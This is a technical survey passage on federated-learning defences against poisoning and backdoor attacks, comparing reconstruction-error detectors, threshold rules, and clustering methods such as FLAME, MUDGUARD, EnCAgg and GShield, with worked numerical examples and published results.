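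In a two-parameter example, the normal updates lie close to a line through the origin and (3, 4). The encoder computes $z = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and the decoder returns $(0.6z, 0.8z)$. An honest update of (3.2, 3.9) gives $z = 5.04$, and the decoder reconstructs it as (3.02, 4.03), with a squared error of 0.05. The last column of the table shows a nonlinear version that replaces negative values of $z$ with zero.

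| Update | Error, linear | Error, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| (3.2, 3.9), honest | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (32, 39), boosted tenfold | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| (−3.2, −3.9), reversed | 0.05 | 25.45 |
| (4, −3), at right angles to the line | 25 | 25 |

The linear autoencoder reconstructs the reversed update as accurately as the original because the line extends in both directions. The nonlinear version detects the reversal. Boosting multiplies the error by 100 in both versions, but a boosted update exactly on the line, such as (30, 40), has no error.

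### The variational form

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to the code. For each entry $j$, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the network draws $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard Gaussian noise. With suitable scaling, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_j^2\right),$$

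where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1. It discourages the network from memorising a separate code for each training vector, and the noise forces similar codes to produce similar reconstructions.

A conditional VAE also gives its encoder and decoder extra information, such as a class label. *FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on a conditional VAE and describes variational reconstruction error as a more objective score than the errors of plain autoencoders or PCA. Its experiments don't compare the three, so they provide no evidence that the variational form detects attacks better.

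### Credit scores for clients

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, used reconstruction errors to decide how much weight each client should have in the average. They first convert client $k$'s error into an anomaly score,

$$A_k = \frac{1 + \text{Err}_k}{1 + \min_j \text{Err}_j},$$

which is 1 for the client with the lowest error and higher for the rest. The client's credit score, its weight in the average, is

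$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds. The setting $L$ controls how strongly the server penalises high errors. They used $L = 2$.

Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and the seven honest clients have an error of 0 while the three malicious clients have an error of 3. The malicious clients have an anomaly score of 4, so each gets a sixteenth of an honest client's weight, and their combined share falls from 30% to 2.6%. But the 1s in the formula make the result depend on the scale of the errors. If the malicious errors were 0.03, with everything else in proportion, the malicious clients would keep 28.8% of the weight. A malicious client could also recover its full weight in the original example by claiming to have 16 times as much data.

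In the second version, the server gives zero weight to any client whose anomaly score exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues suggested the mean or the median score as the threshold, but tested only the mean.

The experiment used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and treated each of its 3,500 writers as a client. Twenty clients took part in each round, six of them malicious. The autoencoder had hidden layers of 64, 32, 32 and 64 units. It took as input 3,000 weights sampled from the federated model's last convolutional layer, well under 1% of that model's parameters.

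The attacks were sign flipping, additive noise, and training to increase the error. Both versions did better than Krum, the trimmed mean, and the geometric median. Thresholding came close to the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack. The autoencoder approach beat the geometric median by at least 10% under sign flipping.

The autoencoder learned from updates the server collected before detection began. The paper doesn't explain how the server could know that those updates came from honest clients. If malicious clients had contributed to them, the autoencoder might have learned to reconstruct their attacks.

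### A detector trained on public data

Li and colleagues' 2020 system trains its detector before any client takes part. The server trains a model of the same design as the federated model on public data and records its weights during training. It then trains a VAE, with two hidden layers of 500 units and a code of 100 entries, on sampled entries of those weights. In each round, the server computes a reconstruction error for every client and rejects the clients whose error is above the mean.

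The tests covered three datasets, spanning image classification and sentiment analysis, with 100 clients in each round and 20 to 50 of them malicious. Detection performance, measured by the F1 score, ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A score of 1.00 means the server rejected every malicious update and no honest ones. The 0.87 is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the malicious fraction for these scores. If 30 of 100 clients were malicious, the server could have caught all 30 and wrongly rejected 9 honest clients, or caught only 23 and rejected no honest ones. The second outcome could be far worse if the seven missed updates carried a boosted backdoor.

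The detector's training data was also nearly ideal. The "public" data came from the test portions of the same datasets the clients used, so the VAE learned from weights trained on closely matching examples. The scores therefore measure how well the method works when the server has very suitable data, which it might not have in practice.

### Rejecting every error above the mean

The 2020 system, like CosDefense, uses the mean as its threshold, so both reject at least one client in almost every round, even when all the clients are honest.

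Suppose ten honest clients have errors of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7. The server rejects clients whose error is above the mean, which is 1.08, so it rejects the last four. Li and colleagues respond to the objection that this excludes honest clients by reporting that accuracy fell negligibly when they ran the system with only honest clients. That is plausible if the rejected clients' data resembles everyone else's, as it did in other tests where filters discarded many honest updates without harm. But if a client's unusual data gave it a high error in every round, the server would keep rejecting it.

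*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) is a defence that examines how client models respond to random inputs. It uses a more lenient threshold, rejecting only errors more than two standard deviations above the mean.

The table compares five rules in three rounds. In the second round, three malicious clients with errors of 5, 6 and 7 replace the last three honest clients. In the third, the malicious client with an error of 7 becomes a decoy with an error of 100. The fixed threshold is 2.

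| Reject errors above | All honest | Three malicious | Three malicious, one a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 4 honest | All 3 malicious | Only the decoy |
| The median | 5 honest | All 3 malicious, 2 honest | All 3 malicious, 2 honest |
| Three times the median | Nobody | All 3 malicious | All 3 malicious |
| The mean plus two standard deviations | Nobody | Nobody | Only the decoy |
| A fixed threshold | Nobody | All 3 malicious | All 3 malicious |

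The mean works perfectly in the second round because the malicious errors raise it above every honest error. The decoy also raises the mean, but to 11.7, well above the other two malicious errors.

A decoy barely shifts the median reconstruction error, but using the median as the threshold always discards about half the clients. A threshold of three times the median avoids this, if that multiple suits the range of honest errors. Any rule based on the median also needs a majority of clients to be honest.

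The rule with two standard deviations misses the attackers in the second round because their errors increase the standard deviation as well as the mean. If a fraction $e$ of clients is malicious and their errors are all higher than the honest ones by the same gap $\Delta$, the mean rises by $e\Delta$ and the standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. With a threshold of $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean, the server rejects the malicious clients only if

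$$(1-e)\Delta > \lambda\Delta\sqrt{e(1-e)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad e < \frac{1}{1+\lambda^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the malicious fraction has to be below 20% for the server to catch every malicious client. This is the same limit as in Cantelli's inequality, which Hallaji and colleagues cite to justify the form of their threshold. However the errors are distributed, fewer than a fifth of them can be more than two standard deviations above the mean. The inequality therefore limits both how many honest clients the server can reject by mistake and how many malicious clients it can catch.

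FedNIA's threat model allows almost half the clients to be malicious, but the experiments stop at 20%, or ten clients out of 50. At that level the server can reject at most nine clients, so at least one malicious update gets through in every round. If the ten malicious updates had similar reconstruction errors, all ten would get through. The paper still reports that FedNIA remained largely robust as the malicious fraction rose. This could be because the errors varied enough for the server to reject some of the malicious updates, or because averaging diluted those it missed.

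With a fixed threshold, the decision to filter out a client's update depends only on that client's own reconstruction error, so other clients can't affect it during the round. But the server has to choose the threshold in advance, and the right value changes as training progresses.

### Public data instead of an honest majority

A detector trained in advance doesn't need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones. If four honest clients have an error of 1 and six malicious clients have an error of 6, the mean is 4, and a server that uses the mean as its threshold rejects all six malicious clients. A filter that accepted the largest cluster would accept the malicious clients in this example. Tests with 50 malicious clients out of 100 are therefore within the 2020 system's scope.

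The system depends on public data similar enough to the clients' private data to produce similar weights. If the data were poorly matched, honest clients would also have high reconstruction errors. Bellafqira and colleagues call the need for normal training examples a strong assumption, because the server can't easily be sure which examples are clean. A later alternative uses a few trusted clients as a reference.

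The detector can also go out of date. Its VAE's training data can include weights recorded throughout a centralised training run, which covers different stages of learning, but a global model trained by clients may still take a different path. Suppose the VAE behaves like PCA and reconstructs nothing outside the directions it has learned. At first, the part of each client's weights outside those directions has length 1 for honest clients and 3 for malicious ones, so their squared errors are 1 and 9. If the global model then moves 10 units in an unfamiliar direction, every client's local model moves with it. A malicious client whose own deviation is at right angles to that movement now has an error of $10^2 + 3^2 = 109$. An honest client's error can be anywhere from $9^2 = 81$ to $11^2 = 121$, depending on the direction of its deviation.

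The server could reduce this problem by subtracting the global model and examining updates instead of weights. But updates tend to get shorter during training. If all the updates halve in length, their squared errors fall to about a quarter. The malicious errors of 5, 6 and 7 would become 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and all three would pass the fixed threshold of 2. A threshold set at the mean error or a multiple of the median would fall along with the errors.

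### Learning from the first rounds

*FREPD* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for public data by assuming that every client is honest for the first five rounds. The server trains a VAE on the updates from those rounds, then fits a probability distribution to their reconstruction errors. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how closely a distribution fits the data, to choose among eight types of distribution, including the normal and gamma.

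In later rounds, the server first rejects updates whose reconstruction error is above the mean. It then uses the fitted distribution to estimate how likely each remaining error is to come from an honest client, and accepts updates with "higher probability than 90%" of the rest. Read literally, this rule would accept only about one update in ten. The intended rule may have been to reject the least likely tenth. Under either reading, the second check can only increase the number of honest clients rejected.

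The FREPD paper provides an outside test of the 2020 system, which Gu and colleagues call Spectral. They compared the two defences under model-replacement attacks on MNIST, with 1,000 clients holding two digits each and 50 selected per round. With one malicious client, the 2020 system was among the second-best defences, behind FREPD. With 30% of the selected clients malicious, the 2020 system had high backdoor accuracy because the server accepted some malicious updates. FREPD had the lowest backdoor accuracy and the highest main-task accuracy.

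The comparison doesn't show how much the fitted distribution helped, because FREPD also combined the accepted updates with the geometric median, while the 2020 system used plain averaging. The geometric median alone also did well against one attacker, though not when 30% of clients were attackers.

In the untargeted attack tests, malicious clients flipped the sign of their updates and multiplied them by four, added noise with a standard deviation of 20, or set every parameter to 100. A simple limit on update norm would probably catch most of these, so success against them is weak evidence that a VAE is useful.

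The first five rounds are also a poor sample of later training. With 50 clients per round, they provide only 250 updates, all from the period when updates are usually changing fastest. An attacker who joins from the start also contributes to the data that the detector is trained to treat as normal.

### Reconstructing a model's responses

FedCAM and FedNIA compare activations (the outputs of a network's hidden units) instead of weights. An activation depends on many weights at once, so it can reveal changes that would not appear in a small sample of weights.

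In FedCAM, the server runs each client's model on 100 labelled images from the test set and records the second-to-last layer's activations. It subtracts the geometric median of the round's activations and passes the results to a conditional VAE, along with the images' labels. The server trains the VAE beforehand, using copies of a model that it trained on the same 100 images and saved after every epoch. It again rejects every client whose reconstruction error is above the mean. Subtracting the geometric median makes an honest majority necessary again, because malicious clients could otherwise control the reference point.

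Bellafqira and colleagues tested FedCAM on IID MNIST data, with 50 of 1,000 clients taking part in each round and 10% or 30% malicious. The backdoor used a white square of 10 by 10 pixels to make the model classify 8s as 3s. FedCAM neutralised the backdoor from the start of training and kept main-task accuracy at about 90%, close to the level without an attack. The square covers about 13% of the image, so the test provides little evidence about subtler triggers.

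The FedCAM paper compares its method with FedCVAE, an earlier defence that did worse against the backdoor. According to the paper, FedCVAE subtracts the geometric median from each client's sampled weights and passes the result through an untrained conditional VAE. Reconstruction error is low for vectors near zero and high for distant ones, so FedCVAE is close to a distance check. The comparison therefore can't show that FedCAM's trained VAE is better than a simpler measure of activations.

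In each round of FedNIA, the server feeds 100 random noise inputs, rather than images, to the global model and updates an autoencoder on the resulting activations, with a separate part for each layer. It then averages each client model's activations on the same inputs and computes their reconstruction error. Updating the autoencoder every round keeps it current as the global model changes, and the current round's clients can't influence it. Their earlier updates shaped the global model, though, so FedNIA still assumes that most clients are honest.

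In each round, the published algorithm trains the autoencoder on a single vector, the average of the global model's activations. The autoencoder could fit this vector by returning it for every input, and the reconstruction error would then only measure the distance between a client's average activations and the global model's. However, the settings specify batches of ten, which suggests that the code may train on the individual activations.

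Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with non-IID data (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$) and 500 training rounds. FedNIA did better than the other defences against label flipping, backdoors and corrupted images. The differences were smaller for untargeted attacks. In a separate test with 100 honest clients, FedNIA learned more slowly than plain averaging at first but later matched or exceeded its accuracy.

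### Coarse checks and repairs

*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) uses a coarse check to choose which local models to trust, then trains an autoencoder on those models. The server rejects any client whose reconstruction error is above the average. Training on local models lets the detector follow the current models without public data, but a malicious model that passes the coarse check also helps to train the autoencoder. If the trusted set is small, the autoencoder could memorise it and give honest clients outside it high errors.

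*A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) repairs suspicious vectors instead of rejecting them. After earlier checks, the server computes the reconstruction error of each client's momentum vector, which combines recent updates, and uses k-means to split the errors into two groups. It replaces the vectors in the high-error group with their reconstructions. With a linear autoencoder, this removes everything outside the learned directions, so an honest client flagged by mistake keeps most of its influence, but a malicious change along those directions would also remain.

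*Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning* applies an autoencoder to updates that already contain random noise for privacy. Independent noise has no pattern for the autoencoder to learn, so it sets a minimum reconstruction error. In the linear case, noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ entries adds about $(d-k)s^2$ to the error, where $k$ is the length of the code. An attack would be hard to detect if it added much less error than the normal variation in this amount.

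*Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection via Gradient and Reconstruction Analysis* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) uses autoencoders to reconstruct the clients' training data instead of their updates. Each client trains an autoencoder on its own examples, and a high reconstruction error suggests poisoned data. The server can't see those examples, so a malicious client could misreport its error.

### Attacks with a low reconstruction error

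An attacker can evade these filters without knowing the threshold, because an update with a lower reconstruction error than most honest updates passes all five rules in the table. To get a low error, the attacker can use reconstruction error as the penalty for abnormality in the constrain-and-scale attack. If the attacker has a copy of the autoencoder, they can calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the penalty. Otherwise, they could train a similar autoencoder on the public data or on honest updates from their own clients.

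Such an attack can cause the mean threshold to reject honest clients. Suppose seven honest clients have errors of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, and three malicious clients train their errors down to 0.3. The mean is 0.71, so the server rejects five honest clients and accepts all three attackers. The malicious share rises from 30% of submitted updates to 60% of accepted ones. A median threshold gives the same result, while the fixed threshold accepts everyone and leaves the share at 30%.

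In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues dismiss this kind of evasion without testing it. Hallaji and colleagues tested adaptive attackers against FedNIA and report fairly stable accuracy, but those attackers knew nothing about the server's defence, so they couldn't train against its reconstruction error.

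## Deciding which group is malicious

Clustering groups similar updates but does not identify which group comes from malicious clients. Suppose five clients send +0.1 and five send −0.1. The first five could be honest and the others malicious, or the other way round. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers must be wrong in one of them. The server has to know or assume something else about the clients to choose between the groups.

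### What each rule assumes

| Rule | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest cluster | Honest clients outnumber malicious ones and group together | A malicious majority in the round |
| Reject the tightest cluster | Malicious updates are more alike than honest ones | A lone attacker, or attackers who vary their updates |
| Keep the updates closest to their neighbours | Honest updates lie closer together than malicious ones | A few identical malicious updates |
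| Keep the group closest to the global model | Harmful updates change the model more than honest ones | Attackers who shrink their updates |
| Keep the cluster with known honest clients | The known clients are honest, and other honest clients resemble them | A compromised reference client |

Most of the clustering filters described so far, including Auror, FLAME, FreqFed and XMAM, keep the largest cluster. FoolsGold is closer to the second rule, because it gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually similar. This approach would have worked in MUDGUARD's small backdoor experiment, where the malicious updates were almost identical and the honest ones were nearly at right angles to each other. It could also work against a malicious majority. But when clients run federated averaging on IID data, honest updates can point in almost the same direction, and FoolsGold would then penalise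 honest clients.

Krum does the opposite of FoolsGold and favours updates with close neighbours. It scores each of $n$ clients by the sum of squared distances to its $n - c - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $c$ is the assumed number of malicious clients, and picks the update with the lowest score. Suppose seven honest updates are each 1.0 apart, which can roughly happen in high dimensions, and three identical malicious updates are each 1.1 from every honest one. With $c = 3$, each score uses five neighbours. An honest client scores 5.0, while a malicious client scores only 3 × 1.21 = 3.63 because two of its neighbours are at distance zero. Krum therefore picks a malicious update even though 70% of clients are honest.

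### An honest majority overall can fail in a round

Rules that rely on an honest majority need one in every round, not just among all the clients. If the server draws $s$ clients at random from $N$, of which $M$ are malicious, the number of malicious clients $X$ follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$\Pr[X \ge s/2] = \sum_{x \ge s/2} \frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{s-x}}{\binom{N}{s}} .$$

With 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, and ten sampled per round, the chance of sampling exactly five malicious clients is 5.3%, six 1.2%, and seven or more 0.2%. Honest clients are therefore not a majority in about 6.7% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 99.9%.

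Larger samples help a great deal if the malicious fraction is well below half, but less if it is close to half. The table shows how often malicious clients make up at least half of the sample.

| Clients sampled from 100 | 25 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 30 | 0.03% | 13% |
| 50 | About 1 in 2 billion | 3.3% |

Even a 0.6% risk per round means about six rounds in a thousand. A larger pool of clients doesn't reduce the risk by itself. If a quarter of the clients in a pool of one million are malicious and the server still samples ten, the risk rises slightly, to 7.8%.

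Attackers who communicate could exploit these rounds. Each attacker knows when the server has selected it, so together they can count how many of them are taking part. If they also know the sample size, they can train honestly until they hold a majority and attack only then. Tracking each client's record would reveal nothing suspicious before the attack.

### FLAME above and below half

FLAME relies on most clients being honest. Nguyen and colleagues tested this limit by raising the fraction of malicious clients from 25% to 60%. The filter worked when fewer than half of the clients were malicious, accepted every model at exactly half, and mostly admitted malicious models above half.

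The change is abrupt because the minimum cluster size is 51 for 100 clients. 49 malicious clients can't form a cluster alone, but 60 can, and the server then rejects honest clients as outliers. Clipping also becomes unreliable at this point, because attackers who control more than half of the updates can set the median length as high as they like.

Wang and colleagues compared several defences on MNIST and also found that accuracy under FLAME dropped abruptly to the level of plain averaging when at least half the clients were malicious. Under ordinary backdoor attacks, backdoor accuracy jumped to 100% when 40% to 50% of clients were malicious.

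### Separate models for separate clusters

MUDGUARD does not need to label clusters as malicious or benign. In each round, the server clusters the clients with DBSCAN, averages each cluster separately, and returns each average only to the clients in that cluster. If the clustering is correct, malicious clients poison only their own model, however many of them there are. Wang and colleagues call this model segmentation.

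The tests used MNIST with 100 clients and moderately non-IID data. The table compares the honest clients' model with one trained by the same number of honest clients and no attackers. The Krum attack is untargeted and designed to defeat Krum, and the edge-case attack uses handwritten 7s in an unusual style, labelled as 1s.

| Malicious fraction | Accuracy, no attackers | Accuracy, Krum attack | Backdoor accuracy, pixel trigger | Backdoor accuracy, edge-case |
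|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 0.2% | 9.3% |

These are strong results with so many malicious clients, although the edge-case figures at 70% and 90% exceed the 0% to 5% given in the paper's abstract. Wang and colleagues also tested a backdoor trained to keep its updates close to honest ones by MUDGUARD's own distance measure. Backdoor accuracy was close to 100% without a defence but at most 0.5% with MUDGUARD, even when 90% of clients were malicious.

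Malicious clusters were averaged separately, so the attackers had their own model. When they sent random noise, its accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. When they flipped labels, it learned the false labels and its accuracy on the true ones fell to zero.

The scheme relies entirely on separating malicious clients from honest ones, and errors matter more as the malicious fraction rises. If 90 of 100 clients are malicious, ten attackers placed in the honest cluster would make up half of it, whereas if only ten are malicious, all ten would make up a tenth. Mixed clusters occurred early in training, when label-flipping and Krum-style attacks had not yet moved the malicious updates far from the honest ones.

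Wang and colleagues prove that a DBSCAN radius below $\sqrt2$ keeps malicious clients out of the honest cluster, but the proof assumes that honest and malicious updates follow normal distributions. Updates that attackers train to look honest need not follow such a distribution. A small radius can also leave unusual honest clients outside the cluster.

When 60% of clients were malicious, the unencrypted version separated clients with a true-positive rate of 0.90 under the edge-case attack, compared with 0.31 for FLAME's clustering. The encrypted version, which compares only the signs of the updates, reached 0.86.

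The encrypted version also splits the computation among several servers and assumes that more than half of them are honest, instead of assuming this of the clients. A single server could run the clustering, but the clients would then have to trust it with their updates.

Model segmentation also leaves the operator with several models. This is acceptable if each client only wants a model for its own use, but an operator that wants to release one model to everyone still has to decide which cluster is honest. Wang and colleagues could report the honest cluster's accuracy because they had chosen the attackers themselves.

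### Known honest clients

A server that knows a few honest clients can use them to label the clusters. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, also use the known clients to set the DBSCAN radius in each round. The server needs at least two, and their limit is half of all the honest clients. It works as follows:

1. Project all the updates onto their first two principal components.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of known honest clients, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
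3. Use a distance near the low end as the radius. The setting is 0.2, so with five known clients and ten pairs, the server uses the second-smallest distance.
4. Run DBSCAN and keep the cluster that contains the two clients whose distance set the radius. If they are in no cluster and there are several to choose from, keep the one whose centre is nearest to them.
5. From that cluster, remove every update more than three radii from all the known honest clients.
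6. Cluster again, this time including the updates that the first pass left unassigned, and average the real updates in the honest cluster.

The fifth step prevents attackers from building a chain of updates that starts beside an honest client and leads far from it. Before the second clustering, a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. These points can connect isolated honest updates to the cluster, but the server leaves the artificial points out of the average. If the second clustering still can't identify an honest cluster, the server averages only the known honest clients.

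Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, and the table shows accuracy under the min-max attack. DPFLA is a k-means defence that keeps the larger of two clusters. In FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, the server trains on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way as its own.

| Defence | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
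| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 43.3% | 15.6% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 71.4% | 17.1% |
| DPFLA | 81.5% | 41.4% | 16.9% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 53.4% | 19.0% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 80.6% | 80.4% |

The malicious clients decide independently in each round whether to attack, so the percentages are upper limits on the share of clients attacking, and some rounds may have had an honest majority. Even so, the other defences failed at 60%, while EnCAgg lost almost no accuracy.

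The method also stayed effective on news recommendation with 50 clients. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks an article the user clicked above one they didn't (guessing gives 50%). AUC fell only from 65.2% with no attack to 62.3% with up to 80% of clients malicious. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to having fewer honest clients to learn from.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to average the known honest clients and ignore everyone else. When 60% of the 20 clients are malicious, eight are honest, and the server may know up to four of them. Those four might train a fairly good model by themselves. EnCAgg is worth its complexity only if it recovers enough of the other honest updates to beat this baseline.

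In an ablation on news recommendation with 10% of clients malicious, removing the artificial points lowered performance by about 0.1 points, removing the projection lowered it by about 0.7, and removing both lowered it by about 1.3. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from the density clustering and the known clients.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know the honest updates and the full procedure. These attackers stay close to an honest update in the two-dimensional projection and put the harmful changes in directions the projection discards. With 60% of clients malicious, accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 73.1% for plain averaging under the same attack.

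The earlier variance argument suggests why the projection is hard to exploit completely. If many attackers share a large hidden shift, the shift adds enough variance to become one of the top two components, and it then appears in the projection. When attackers make up 60% of clients and otherwise scatter as honest ones do, they can move the average by about 1.2 times the honest standard deviation along the second component before this happens, which still allows some damage in every round.

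Zhang and colleagues' method needs some trusted clients, though they say it doesn't need trusted data. These clients could be devices the operator runs itself or hospitals it vouches for. If an attacker later takes over one of them, the server will accept malicious updates close to that client's as honest. The trusted clients also need to be typical. If they all hold similar data, the radius will be small, and the server may exclude honest clients with other kinds of data.

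### A trusted opening phase

*GSHIELD* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that no client attacks during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, much as FREPD does. In each of these rounds, the server computes cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two groups with k-means, and keeps the larger, denser group. It then records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarities, averaged over these rounds.

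Afterwards, the server accepts client $i$ only if its similarity score $\text{sim}_i$ satisfies

$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z .$$

If $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $z = 2$, the server accepts scores from 0.4 to 0.8. It therefore rejects updates that are either too similar or too different.

Sameera and colleagues tested label flipping with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, and non-IID data (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$). The table gives recall on the attacked class when 25% of clients are malicious. The first two datasets contain network traffic records.

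| Dataset | GShield, 5 trusted rounds | FLAME, 5 | GShield, 15 trusted rounds | FLAME, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 76.8% | 0.2% | 62.3% | 1.8% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 83.7% | 54.9% | 91.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| EMNIST digits | 97.9% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 86.7% |

GShield's advantage ranges from very large to negligible. The improvement of 43% to 65% claimed in the abstract is in percentage points and matches only one setting, CIC-Darknet2020 with a malicious share of 5% and five trusted rounds.

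GShield's recall fell by 9.6 points on EMNIST and 14.6 on CIC-Darknet2020 when the trusted phase was longer, even though the server saw more honest updates and the attackers had fewer rounds in which to do damage. One possible reason is that the similarity between honest clients changes during training, so an average over 15 early rounds describes later updates poorly.

The opening phase doesn't necessarily remove the need for an honest majority later on. The published algorithm doesn't specify what each client's similarity score compares it with. Suppose the score is the client's average similarity to everyone else in the round. Honest updates have a similarity of 0.6 with one another and 0 with malicious ones, and malicious updates have a similarity of 0.9 with one another. These are the approximate scores:

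| Malicious fraction | Honest score | Malicious score | Accepted range 0.4–0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.23 | Accepts honest clients |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.54 | Accepts malicious clients |

Even a perfectly clean opening phase leads to the wrong answer when 60% of clients are malicious, because the malicious clients have changed everyone's scores. Comparing each client with a fixed trusted direction would avoid this, but the direction would become outdated as the model learned. The experiments don't cover this problem because at most 25% of their clients were malicious. With 25 of the 50 clients in each round, a malicious majority was practically impossible.

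As with FREPD, an attacker who is present from the start can also shape what the server learns to treat as normal.

### Attackers who don't coordinate

Rules that identify malicious clients as a tight group seem to depend on attackers working together. *XFED* presents an untargeted attack in which malicious clients never communicate, as might happen if malware infected many phones and ran independently on each. Each malicious client uses only its own data and the global models the server sends.

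The attacker first trains an honest local model $W_i$, then sends

$$W_i - \mu\,\frac{W_i}{\|W_i\|} .$$

It chooses $\mu$ from the history of the global model, aiming to go as far as possible without becoming an outlier. For each parameter, it takes the median change between rounds and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. If a parameter's past changes were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the median is 0.2, the median absolute deviation is 0.1, and the result is 0.6. $\mu$ is the length of the vector of these results.

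The table shows accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of clients were malicious. Clipped clustering limits the length of updates, splits them into two clusters and keeps the larger one.

| Dataset | FLAME | Clipped clustering | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.2 | 80.1 | 12.5 | 36.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 21.9 | 53.6 | 8.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 67.5 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
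| Phone motion sensors | 56.2 | 44.3 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |

Eight in ten clients were honest, and all but the motion-sensor data was IID. An honest majority therefore does not make it safe to keep the largest cluster, because malicious updates can join it. The FLAME figures need some caution because the implementation may differ from the original. The appendix to *XFED* describes FLAME as rejecting updates too far from the global model, not as clustering them by angle.

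Attackers who don't coordinate can still send similar updates. They all receive the same global models, so they all compute the same $\mu$. Their local models also consist mostly of the shared global model, so $W_i/\|W_i\|$ is nearly the same vector for each of them. Every attacker therefore adds almost the same shift without exchanging a message. If their honest updates have length $L$ and are at right angles to one another and to this shift, the cosine similarity between two malicious updates is

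$$\frac{\mu^2}{L^2 + \mu^2},$$

which is 0.5 when $\mu = L$ and 0.8 when $\mu = 2L$. This follows from the paper's formulas, which apply the shift to the whole local model. If the code instead applies it to the update $W_i - G_t$, a large enough $\mu$ makes each attacker reverse its own honest update. The malicious updates would then be exactly as alike as the honest updates they came from.

FoolsGold's results fit the idea that the malicious updates were often similar to each other. It lost less than seven points on two of the datasets, where FLAME lost more than 56. But it did badly on the other two, and on MNIST it was weak with few attackers and improved as their number rose. A rule based on similarity may need several attackers to detect the malicious updates.

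FLTrust was the most reliable defence in these tests because the server had its own reference for an honest update. The server derived this reference from a trusted dataset of 100 training examples, with the classes in equal proportion. In a test on shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when one class dominated the trusted dataset. As with EnCAgg's known clients, even a trustworthy reference can lead to wrong decisions if it doesn't represent the other clients' data.

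## When honest clients hold different kinds of data

Honest clients can send very different updates because their data differ, and most filters treat difference as a sign of attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, write the distribution of client $i$'s data as

$$p_i(x, y) = p_i(x \mid y)\,p_i(y),$$

where $x$ is an input and $y$ its label. Clients can have a different mix of classes, $p_i(y)$, or inputs of the same class that look different, $p_i(x \mid y)$. They can also have very different amounts of data.

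### How data differences spread honest updates

The effect of class imbalance is easiest to calculate at the start of training, when a ten-class model gives every class a probability of about 0.1. A client's average bias gradient for class $c$ is then $0.1 - q_c$, where $q_c$ is the class's share of its data. The gradient's length is the distance between the client's mix of classes and an even mix. When data is split among many clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, the average squared distance is about $0.9/(10\alpha + 1)$. The squared distance is about 0.02 for a malicious client that has an even mix but relabels all its 5s as 3s.

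| Dirichlet $\alpha$ | Typical honest distance | Compared with the label flipper | Spread of dataset sizes (standard deviation / mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.2 times | 3% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.7 times | 10% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 2.0 times | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 2.7 times | 45% |
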